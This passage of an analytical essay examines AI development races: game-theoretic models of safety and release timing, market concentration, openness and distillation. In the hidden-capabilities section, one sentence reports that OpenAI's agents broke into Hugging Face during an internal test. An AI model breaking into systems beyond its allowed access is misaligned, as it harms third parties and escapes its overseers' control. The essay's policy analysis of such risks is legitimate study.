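A share of 0.67 is far from a monopoly, so the race doesn't require one developer to take nearly everything. The threshold depends on how much the later market counts and on how risky the products are. If the later market counts only as much as the earlier one (δ = 1), early release becomes an equilibrium at k = 0.67 and the only one at k = 0.84. If each product has a 0.4 chance of being unsafe, early release is an equilibrium only when k is above 0.81, and waiting remains one as well. If the chance is 0.2, early release is profitable enough that the firms would choose it even if they decided together. As in the game with two unsafe teams in the previous section, a race to the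 bottom occurs only in the middle range of risk.

### Similar products and shared dangers

The two products may share a flaw if the firms trained them on similar data by similar methods. One might expect firms to be more careful in that case, but in this example correlation makes the race more likely:

| Correlation of risks | Chance that both products are safe | Early release by both is an equilibrium | It is the only equilibrium |
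|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | above k = 0.60 | above k = 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.595 | above k = 0.58 | above k = 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.70 | above k = 0.57 | above k = 0.64 |

Being first helps a firm only if it later faces competition. If the rival's product is unsafe, testing keeps it off the market, and the firm gets all the customers even if it waited. Correlation between the two products' safety doesn't change either product's chance of being unsafe, but it raises the chance that both are safe, so the firms are more likely to compete later for the same customers.

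If testing is imperfect, correlation has a second effect. A rival's release reveals something about the safety of a firm's own product, so the firm may prefer to let the rival take the risk. Suppose that the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, the chance that they are unsafe is 0.4, and tests catch 85% of unsafe products. Let k be 0.55, with L and δ as before. Each firm expects 0.30 if both release early and 0.27 if both wait. If only one releases early, it expects 0.06, while its rival learns whether the product is safe and expects 0.54. Both therefore wait, although each would do better if both released early.

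Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only from the firms' point of view. In the example, the public is better off if both firms wait when the harm from an unsafe product is more than about 3.4 times the benefit of a safe product in one period. A strong first-mover advantage would remove the free riding. At k = 0.9, both firms would release early, which would benefit them but could be terrible for everyone else.

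Two features of the model limit how far its results apply to AI. Firms in the model choose only when to release, not how much to spend on safety. They can also withdraw an unsafe product before it does any more harm, which an AI developer can't do once people have downloaded the weights.

### Laggards that give up and leaders that relax

One objection is that a winner-takes-all race may be short, because developers far behind the leader may see that they can't win and stop taking risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of races between states, finds that a laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, if it is not very capable or the rivals are only moderately adversarial. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By their account, Argentina and Brazil have the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but are unwilling to risk a race they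 would start far behind. They attribute North Korea's willingness to develop such weapons to its high enmity.

This objection is strongest when the loser still gets something. If the higher score always wins and everyone knows the capabilities, the laggard's equilibrium safety is 1 − e times the leader's. With a capability gap of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.4 and the laggard 0.2. With e = 1, the laggard takes no precautions because it has nothing to lose. This is harmless only if the laggard can't win by luck and can't cause a disaster without winning.

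People who fall behind don't reliably give up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They were playing an idealised game, so the result may not carry over to companies, which have boards and lawyers, but it goes against the assumption that falling behind makes competitors careful.

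A related objection, which holds in the basic model, is that a leader whose position is secure can be more careful. A lasting lead makes developers race harder to get it, but the developer that has it can give up some of it for safety. With public information, the leader takes every precaution only if its capability gap is at least e, because a rival can otherwise make up the difference by cutting safety. For two teams with μ = 1, the gap is this large in 25% of races when e is 0.5 and never when e is 1. If ability matters twice as much (μ = 2), it is this large in 25% of races even at e = 1.

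Closely matched competitors behave differently when they know each other's progress. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority in the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. He then gave priority to the delayed Vanguard project. A Vanguard test failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this example to show that news of a close rival can start a race. The case is better evidence of an effect on speed than on safety, since a launch can fail for many reasons other than haste.

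### If the winner would suffer too

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the danger of catastrophe does not restrain a winner-takes-all race, even though winning is worth little if the winner's own AI causes one. In an ordinary technology race, a company can wait and profit from the leader's mistakes. If the leader's mistake ruins everyone, waiting does not protect the company, so the paper concludes that waiting has almost no value.

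That argument explains why a developer can't protect itself by waiting, but holding back also makes the developer less likely to cause the catastrophe itself. Whether this is reason enough to hold back depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats the two outcomes separately in a model of two states competing to build artificial superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and losing control of the AI carries a penalty of C. W is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the winner takes all. Losing control can therefore be worse than losing the race even when the winner takes all.

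This gives a simple link to the basic model. If the payoffs are rescaled so that a disaster counts as 0 and a safe win as 1, enmity is

**e = W / (1 + C)**

If the winner takes everything, W is 1. In that case, e is 1 if losing control is no worse than losing the race (C = 0), but 0.2 if losing control is four times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 4). A state can therefore be certain that the winner will take everything and still have little reason to take risks, if it thinks losing control would be bad enough.

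The 15% risk of catastrophe applies if a racing state wins, and a state that pauses runs no such risk. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these equilibria:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Decisiveness (m) | Both race | Both race, or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | C below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | above 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 10 | C below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | above 5.91 |
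| 1 | 5 | C below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | above 2.16 |

Lowering either the winner's advantage or decisiveness makes a pause easier to sustain, as the earlier models would suggest. The paper measures uncertainty as the inverse of m. Even when the winner takes all, both states can benefit from restraint if losing control is bad enough. In the middle range, restraint also requires them to trust each other.

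The model may understate how hard restraint is, because it fixes the risk from racing at 15%. If a state got the same head start but thought the risk was only 1.5%, a mutual pause in the first row of the table would be stable only if C was above about 25. A state that considers a catastrophe appalling but unlikely may therefore still race.

A capability gap creates a different problem, because the leader can be cautious but can't make the race safe by itself. If we use the first row again with C equal to 2, and one state has a lead of 0.2, that lead is more than the head start of 0.15 that the other could gain by racing. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, but the laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The overall chance of losing control is almost 6%, compared with 15% if both race and zero if both pause.

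The paper is a preprint about governments, whose payoffs differ from companies' in at least one respect. A government that loses control of an AI has to worry about its whole population, but a company can lose no more than its own value, however much it harms others. The people who run a company may care about much more than that, but if its decisions follow only its profits, C is small and the case for voluntary restraint is weak.

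### When the belief is wrong

Developers act on what they expect to happen, so their choices in these models depend on what they believe W, k and m to be. In the timing example, suppose the true share is k = 0.55. Both firms would wait if they knew this. If both believe that k is 0.70, both release early, and each gets 0.705 instead of 0.805. Because they release at the same time, neither learns what share a firm would have kept by being first, so racing does not correct their mistake.

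Developers could be wrong to assume that the winner will take all. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that several developers might achieve advanced AI within a short time, or that espionage, independent discovery and the spread of the technology might prevent anyone from monopolising it. Judging whether one developer is likely to capture the market requires market data. But evidence that no developer will do so would reduce the risk only if developers knew about it and believed it.

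*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible people to cut corners. In its view, officials might come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control because they found falling behind unacceptable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar conclusion from the case in which states perceive coming second as infinitely bad, so that no finite harm from a catastrophe can outweigh it. A government that refuses even to consider losing the race behaves as if this were true, though hardly anyone would defend it as an estimate.

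Mistakes about rivals have driven dangerous projects before. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein saying he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. They also warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can make a race more dangerous. If developers believe progress is more predictable than it is, they overestimate m, and so overestimate how much they gain by dropping each precaution.

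Perceptions can also shift towards caution. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that the perceived cost of losing control, C, has been rising. Its evidence includes the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which attracted more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI posed risks to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. But the incentive to race depends on the ratio W/(1 + C), and this evidence concerns only C. The ratio might not fall if governments also became more convinced that the winner would dominate, a view Vladimir Putin expressed in 2017 when he said that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

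One developer with the wrong belief may be enough to cause a race. Suppose two equally capable states face the conditions in the first row of the table, and each knows what the other believes. One puts C at 1 and the other at 8. The first races whatever its rival does. The second would willingly join a mutual pause, but since its rival is racing, it does better by racing too.

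## Whether one developer is likely to capture the market

The market for foundation models has already moved away from a single leader once. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, recall that when they circulated a first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's products and the Microsoft products that ran on its models took 69% of spending on generative AI, while Google took 7%. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra still thought the market might tip towards one company or a few, as the markets for search engines and social networks had after years of fierce competition.

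### The case for concentration

A developer pays much of the cost of a model before the model has any customers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and that spending on frontier training runs had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. Once a model is trained, each answer costs little to produce, and one model can serve many kinds of customer. A developer with many customers can therefore spread its training costs over more sales than a small one can.

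If training costs grow faster than the market, fewer companies can afford to compete. Suppose, with invented figures, that customers pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and that staying at the frontier costs each developer $15 billion a year. The market can then support four developers. If the cost per developer triples, the market can support only two if it doubles in size, but five if it quadruples. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster. They think rising costs helped push several start-ups out in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff alongside a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai.

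The barrier to entry has risen since. A one-gigawatt data centre campus costs roughly $45 billion and takes one to two years to build. A newcomer with a better training method would need comparable hardware to exploit it fully, and the established companies could copy the method in the meantime. But this keeps out poorly funded entrants more than rich ones. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, had one of the three highest-rated models within 17 months of its founding.

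Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, ask instead what stops rivals from copying an innovation. They argue that patents do little in this industry and that secrecy works only for a while, because engineers change employers and weights leak. By the end of 2023, 30% of the language models that start-ups and academic groups had introduced were built on Meta's leaked LLaMA or its direct descendants. Yet customers kept adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Similarly, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk stayed dominant in synthetic insulin for decades after their patents on the formulation expired.

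In their view, a leader is protected by its control of complementary assets, the things a company needs to turn an invention into a product people will pay for. They name six: computing power for training, the capacity to serve users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and the improvement that comes from users' activity. Safety procedures could help an incumbent keep its market because, if regulators imposed strict requirements, companies that already had testing teams and a record with regulators would find it easier to comply.

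User feedback is the mechanism that people who remember the rise of Google and Facebook are most likely to overestimate. More users give a developer more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra accept that this happens but note that user data is not the main source of improvement in foundation models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that data can favour the company that is behind if each extra batch adds much less than the one before. Azoulay and colleagues think it is too early to say whether training on human feedback will favour companies with many users. A ChatGPT user also gains little directly when a friend joins, unlike a member of a social network.

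Users' habits may protect a leading developer better than its data does. A flat monthly subscription discourages people from paying for a second one, and a chatbot that remembers months of conversations is harder to leave. Companies that use models through an API can switch more easily, especially if suppliers have similar interfaces.

Control of chips could also decide who competes, but Nvidia's dominance in chips has not so far produced one dominant developer. Korinek and Vipra report an early 2024 estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data centre graphics chips, and it sold to all the leading developers. They worry more about companies that sell a model and also control something their rivals need. Google designs its own AI chips and has built its models into Gmail and its office software. Microsoft was developing models to compete with OpenAI's while it was OpenAI's exclusive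 cloud provider, a role that gave it a way to hurt OpenAI. In its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI asked investors, including Nvidia, not to back its rivals.

Azoulay and colleagues expect these advantages to produce an oligopoly, a market with a few dominant sellers rather than one, in which newcomers mostly build applications on other companies' models. They add that a "rogue" technology giant could prevent even the oligopoly by giving its models away because it makes money elsewhere, much as Google did with Android. They had Meta in mind, but several Chinese companies now do the same.

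### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into one capability index, counted 17 changes of the top model between February 2024 and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. If some of those changes were a company replacing its own model, the lead passed between companies fewer than 17 times. The index mainly covers models that outsiders can test, so a developer can lose first place while keeping a stronger model to itself.

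Lower-ranked models have also moved closer to the leader. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) analysed ratings from LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and its margin over the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. Under the rating formula, a 100-point lead means voters prefer the leader's answer 64% of the time.

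Raman and colleagues also found that developers improve most where they are weakest. When a developer was 10 points further behind in a category, such as mathematics or creative writing, its next release gained an average of 4.8 points more in that category. But some differences lasted. After adjusting for each developer's overall strength, 29 of 104 developer-category pairs were consistently above or consistently below average in every quarter. Lasting specialities make it harder for one company to take every customer, because a buyer may want one model for code and another for prose.

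Voters on LM Arena judge individual conversations, so the ratings may not reflect differences that appear only when a model works alone for hours. The narrowing margins are good evidence that many models now give answers people like, but weaker evidence that they could all do the same job.

Open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so a developer that reaches a new level of ability has only a few months before anyone can download a comparable model. This short lag limits what the leader can charge for older abilities, but it can still charge more for the newest ones.

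The clearest evidence against one developer capturing the market is that OpenAI and Anthropic both have annual revenue run rates of tens of billions of dollars. These figures are unaudited, and because a run rate projects recent revenue over a full year, it overstates annual revenue if sales later fall. Run rates also leave out costs. Korinek and Vipra report that, according to many observers, the leading developers' prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of running the models.

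There is much less data on how customers divide their spending. Raman and colleagues used records from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. They measured the effective number of developers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Two developers with half the market each give an effective number of 2, while shares of 80% and 20% give about 1.5. From January 2025 to August 2026, this number grew 2.7-fold on OpenRouter.

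OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use, and its customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy. Software automatically selects the model for some of its traffic. The totals do not show whether the increase comes from existing customers using more suppliers or from new customers with different preferences. They also do not show what happens among people who use only the ChatGPT app, or in companies with a long contract.

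### Two theories of diffusion

Followers might not close the four-month lag, even as AI gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why. Better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. More developers can therefore reach an existing level of ability, which the paper calls the access effect. But the same improvements let the biggest spender get more from its budget, which the paper calls the performance effect. By the time a small developer can afford to match a leading model, the biggest spender has built a better one.

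A simple calculation shows how long the follower has to wait. If budgets stay constant and everyone gets the same improvements in efficiency, then

**lag in years = ln(leader's budget / follower's budget) / ln(g)**

where g is the factor by which a dollar of training goes further each year. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, put g at about 3.9, from a 2.8-fold yearly gain in algorithms and a 1.4-fold gain in hardware. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would then be 3.4 years behind, and one with a tenth would be 1.7 years behind. A lag of four months would require almost two thirds of the leader's budget. Open-weight developers that spend less than that are presumably catching up in other ways, such as by using published methods or training on the leader's answers.

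Pilz and colleagues allow that the leader's advantage fades in some cases. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement has almost no value. Where such a ceiling exists, followers catch up because the leader can no longer improve in ways that matter. The leader may still keep its customers, for example by building its model into products they already use.

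Gundlach and colleagues argue that the whole field may behave somewhat like this. They use a formula that relates training compute, C, to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

**loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)**

C counts arithmetic operations, and no amount of computing brings the loss below 1.7. Suppose two developers each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations. One keeps that budget, while the other increases its spending about 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The formula gives these gaps:

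| Years | Larger developer's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 |

The gap between the two developers peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though one eventually spends 200 million times as much as the other. It shrinks because both are approaching the same lower limit and the larger developer gets there first.

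A small gap in loss can still make a large difference on long jobs. If one model completes each step correctly 99% of the time and another 95% of the time, the first finishes a 50-step job without error in 61% of attempts and the second in 8%. Gundlach and colleagues similarly find that the larger developer's advantage lasts longer when they model tasks that require several correct answers. They are also unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning and to models that train on data they generate themselves. These models don't only learn to predict a fixed body of human text, so the floor in the formula may not limit them.

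Their evidence is also mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens moved closer to the best models at any price. When they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap seemed to stay constant or widen, but they call the data inconclusive.

The theories are compatible, because Pilz and colleagues are mainly explaining who gets to a new ability first, while Gundlach and colleagues are estimating how much better the first model is. A leader could stay in front forever by an ever smaller margin. The value of that margin depends on the use. A slightly better model may add nothing to a meeting summary, but a trading firm can profit from being slightly faster than everyone else. Neither theory predicts a winner among several companies that can all afford the largest training runs, which is the current situation at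 the frontier.

### Prize, decisiveness and persistence

"Winner takes all" combines several assumptions, and the one that fits present evidence worst is that the winner gets the whole prize. If the second-placed developer earns revenue of the same order as the first, a developer that loses the lead isn't left with nothing. In the basic race model, two teams that know nothing about capabilities take every precaution once the loser expects half the winner's payoff. However, revenue is a poor measure of payoff, and the comparison covers only the top two developers. A developer that fell from second place to tenth might lose the income it needs for its next model. Companies may therefore race to stay in a small leading group, even if none of them expects to be the only survivor.

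The evidence on decisiveness also suggests that one developer is unlikely to capture the market, at least for ordinary customers. In November 2024 OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points on LM Arena, so voters preferred it only 55% of the time. On OpenRouter, models within 150 points of the leader accounted for 70% of the tokens that Raman and colleagues could match to a rating. Customers rarely insist on the top model, but they mostly avoid those far behind it. In direct contests such as trading or litigation, a small lead could be worth much more.

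How long a lead will last is harder to judge, because a company's commercial lead can outlast its technical one. In November 2024, OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than its rivals, although their models were nearly as good. Anthropic, which appeared only under "others" in the 2023 market shares, has since reached tens of billions in annualised revenue. OpenAI's early start evidently helped it for years but did not keep out a strong competitor.

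In late 2026, the market is closer to an oligopoly with frequent changes of technical leader than to a monopoly. That doesn't remove the incentive to release early. In the previous section's invented timing example, racing became possible once the first firm expected to keep 58% of the later market. Nobody has measured what share an AI developer keeps by being first.

### When AI does the research

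All of this evidence comes from a period in which people did most of the work of building new models. If developers can use their current models to speed up work on the next ones, the developer with the best model may pull further ahead. Korinek and Vipra call this the intelligence feedback loop and think it could lead to a large monopoly, provided that further progress does not become harder too quickly. In 2024 they cited Google's statement that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code.

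In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

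These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster the company progresses. A model that writes most of the code saves little time if researchers are waiting for chips to run their experiments. Two rivals also reported such progress within weeks of each other, so neither is the only developer with the feedback loop.

Even so, the loop could make a short lead much more valuable. Suppose two developers follow the same path seven weeks apart, and at some point on it AI makes research ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches that point, the leader has worked at ten times the old speed for seven weeks and is 70 weeks of ordinary progress ahead. The rival then speeds up too and stays seven weeks behind, but the gap in ability between their models is now much larger. An open-weight developer four months behind would be more than three years of ordinary progress behind.

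Whether the leader could turn this into a lasting monopoly depends on what it can do in those weeks. It might win long contracts or buy up scarce chips, which would also extend its calendar lead. Pilz and colleagues note that the lead could also grow if large developers used their AI systems to make their own training more efficient, while followers went without those improvements. Leaks, staff moving to rivals and rivals training on the leader's answers would all shorten the lead, though a developer that kept its best model internal would give rivals fewer answers to learn from.

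Public rankings would be slow to show the feedback loop separating one developer from the rest. Epoch AI's count ends in June 2026, partway through the rise that Anthropic reports, and LM Arena can rank only models that developers submit, which excludes internal ones such as OpenAI's mathematics model. If this separation is starting, the gap will probably appear first between the leading developer's internal models and everyone else's public ones.

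## How access changes the race

When a developer releases a model, its rivals can study it, build on it or launch something in reply. A release can therefore change both the size of a developer's lead and how much that lead is worth. Brammer bases her ratings mostly on what rivals can learn:

| Level | Race risk | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 0, fully closed | low | Rivals have little information, and reverse-engineering the model takes a lot of resources |
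| 1, paper publication | medium | A detailed paper may show rivals what the model can do and where they could cut corners |
| 2, query API access | low | As for Level 0 |
| 3, modular API access | medium | Rivals may work out details the developer has not released, and use them to cut corners |
| 4, gated download | medium-high | The baseline for all developers rises to the best downloadable model, but gating may keep some rivals out |
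| 5, non-gated download | high | The baseline rises, and no rival is kept out |
| 6, fully open | high | Everyone has the most advanced open models, so leading labs may have to cut corners to stay competitive |

Brammer assumes in all these ratings that the winner takes all. She means that a model which wins broad adoption gains market share, and so future profits, at its competitors' expense. That is true of almost any market with a limited number of customers, including markets that several firms share for decades. Elsewhere she reports a common expectation that the field will settle on "a few leaders", which would be an oligopoly. She gives no second set of ratings for a shared market, so her matrix can't show how much of the risk depends on a single winner.

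She also keeps the assumption fixed while access changes. If anyone can download a leading model, its maker will find it harder to take the whole market. Wide release therefore weakens the assumption that leads her to rate it as dangerous.

### Bostrom on different kinds of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the basic race model, made a fuller argument six years earlier in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He mainly considers developers that promptly publish their source code, algorithms and scientific insights. If they all do so, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them end up close to the frontier.

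A leader in such a tight race may be unable to pause. Suppose a finished AI needs six more months of work on controls that nobody could have designed before the rest of the system existed. A leader that is three months ahead would lose its lead by doing this work, or by adopting a safeguard that made its AI run a hundred times slower. The more developers there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

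*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a model of two rival countries to illustrate how a lead can improve safety. If both race at full speed, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%, close to the 27% achieved if both pause for 12 months. But the leader can't pause alone for longer than that, because the follower would overtake it. If both pause for 24 months, the chance falls to 7% if the danger ends once the first country completes its transition to advanced AI, but is 79% if the follower still has to complete its own. Anything that narrows the lead shortens the time the leader can pause alone without being overtaken.

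Bostrom judges other kinds of openness differently. He calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much else. Outside critics are especially useful on safety, because developers can fool themselves about it more easily than about performance, which they can measure constantly. He also generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and governance, because it can build trust and favours projects whose goals many people share. He is undecided about openness about capabilities, which helps society prepare but may intensify the race.

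If dangerous AI is far off, code published today would have spread by the time it arrives anyway, so a developer could publish openly now and stop later. But Bostrom notes that openness a developer can reverse is not a credible promise to share the eventual benefits. OpenAI's openness has since proved reversible. Bostrom described it as part of the company's brand in 2017, but in 2026 the company kept its best mathematics model to itself.

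### Building on a rival's release

In the basic race model, a narrower lead can raise the risk of disaster. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its capability lead divided by enmity (e). If the loser gets nothing (e = 1) and a release cuts the lead from 0.4 to 0.2, the risk of disaster rises from 60% to 80%.

The effect of publishing a model depends on the developer's place in the race. A leader that publishes its best model gives away its lead. A developer in fifth place mostly helps those behind it, and the leader's margin over the second-placed developer may not change. Open-weight models run about four months behind the best closed ones, so most open releases probably bring more developers within reach of the frontier without bringing anyone level with the leader.

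A free model also saves money for the firms that use it, which has much the same effect as a larger budget. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, larger budgets per firm always bring artificial general intelligence sooner. Whether they raise or lower the chance that it ends in disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number, above which firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Releasing a free model could therefore reduce the danger in a small industry and increase it in a crowded one, or the reverse.

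### Learning from a rival's answers

Competitors can learn from a hosted model without seeing its weights by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Most leading providers of closed models forbid this.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had complained to a US House committee that Chinese firms were using third-party services to get around its access restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of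 similar conduct, and *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported a further allegation against Moonshot.

These are accusations by competitors and by a rival government. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that CNN asked all three companies for comment, but gives no reply from any of them. Liu also notes that Anthropic, which had long supported restrictions on chip exports to China, used the case to argue for them. China has rejected the American claims and threatened countermeasures, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The same article cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used other developers' models, including one of Moonshot's, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

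Nobody has shown how much distillation helped the accused companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cautions that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector. The number of exchanges shows how much material a company collected, but measuring the benefit would require training the same model with and without that material.

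Even so, the case is evidence against Brammer's low rating for Level 2. She based it on the difficulty of reverse-engineering a hosted model, but a competitor can imitate the model's answers without knowing how it works inside. Distillation therefore narrows leads at Level 2 as well, though it alone is unlikely to take a follower past the model it copies. Anthropic warns that the copies may also lack the original's safeguards.

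Developers have a reason to respond by restricting access. Anthropic already makes Claude Fable 5 less useful to people it suspects of building a rival model. Closing suspicious accounts only partly helps, because foreign developers also buy logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware. The surest protection is to give very few people, or nobody, access to the best model.

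### What a lead is worth

Openness can also reduce how much the winner gains over the loser. Bostrom argues that developers who expect to share in the benefits of AI even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety. Even a leader that doesn't want to share its gains can't charge much for its model once customers can download a comparable one. In the earlier timing example, cutting the first firm's share from 70% to 55% was enough for both firms to wait and test.

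But a shorter lead can also make a developer hurry. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model earns $100 million a month until a free equivalent appears, and nothing after that. Without testing, the model has a 70% chance of working, and two months of testing would raise this to 95%. If the model fails, it earns nothing.

| Free equivalent appears | Expected earnings without testing | With testing |
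|---|---|---|
| 12 months from now | $840 million | $950 million |
| 4 months from now | $280 million | $190 million |
| 4 months after the model's release | $280 million | $380 million |

Copying discourages testing less than independent competition does, even when both shorten the developer's lead to four months. If a rival will publish its own model in four months whether or not the developer tests, testing uses up half the time in which the developer can earn anything, so the developer skips it. But if the rival can only copy the model after its release, testing delays the copy too, and the developer loses no earning time. In practice, open-weight developers do some copying and some independent development.

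### Pressure to release

A launch can draw customers away from competitors, which gives those competitors a reason to launch sooner. When developers launch out of fear of missing out, as in the middle range of the timing example, a convincing rumour of a rival's launch can be enough to start the race.

This pressure exists even when no one publishes weights. Brammer wrote in December 2023 that an "all-out race" was under way among leading labs, and that the companies behind most advanced language models tended to offer them only through chat products and APIs. The race she described was therefore largely between developers at Level 2, where she rates the risk of a race as low. That rating makes sense only as an estimate of how much rivals learn from an API, and it leaves out how they respond when they start losing customers.

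A downloadable release may put more pressure on competitors, because they can't compete with a free model on price and must offer something better. They could launch their next model early, but they could also make the current one more reliable, which might improve safety.

Releases also show developers how far ahead of or behind their rivals they are. In a single race, this knowledge usually raises the risk, as in the basic model. But developers that can respond to each other over several years may need this knowledge to agree on any restraint.

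### Models with the same flaws

If many developers build on one published model, they may all inherit its mistakes. Some people hope that AI systems from many developers would keep each other in check, so that no single failure could do extreme damage. Bostrom replies that systems built from the same template might all have the same flaw in their controls. Openness could increase the number of developers while making their systems more alike, so he considers its effect on diversity unclear.

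As the timing examples showed, similarity can also lead developers either to release earlier or to wait for each other.

### Hidden capabilities

A developer that keeps its models secret gives rivals little to copy, but makes it harder for them to trust that it is holding back. When Fudenberg and Koh add secrecy to their model of the race, each firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time, until the firm deploys them. A firm that races during that time keeps the lead it gains, because both firms are advancing at full speed by the time its rival responds.

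If the hazard is high enough, the firms can still keep to a safe pace no matter how long either could hide cheating. At intermediate levels, they can do so only if the hidden period is short. The table applies the paper's formulas to the growth and discount rates from one of its illustrations, with a constant hazard. The secret gain is how much the cheating firm's extra capability would raise its profits once deployed.

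| Hazard, as a share of the level at which secrecy stops mattering | Largest secret gain that restraint can survive |
|---|---|
| below 50% | none, because the firms race even without secrecy |
| 60% | 9% |
| 75% | 30% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 100% or more | any |

At a hazard of 60%, even a small secret gain destroys restraint. At 90%, restraint holds until cheating would nearly double a firm's profits. Both firms racing is also an equilibrium in every row, so a short hidden period makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

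The model probably understates the problem, because in it a hidden capability earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. In reality, developers can use internal AI models to speed up their next ones, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The model does not imply that firms should publish their weights, because a rival needs to know how capable the hidden AI model is, and a developer can disclose that without letting anyone use it.

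### Early partners

A restricted release gives rivals fewer of the model's answers to train on than a public one, and rivals' customers can't switch to the model unless they are allowed to buy it. But restricted access gives selected organisations a head start. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, for example, could look for flaws in their software before outsiders had access to the same model. Bostrom notes that even a brief period of exclusive knowledge can be profitable, for instance to someone who trades on it before the market reacts.

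The developer may benefit from early access for longer than its partners do. If partners build their own tools around its model before a competitor offers one as good, some will stay with it afterwards. The developer then keeps a larger share of the market, which gives rivals a reason to start their own early-access programmes sooner. Nobody has measured this effect, and it would be small for partners who can easily change suppliers.

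### The dispute of June 2026

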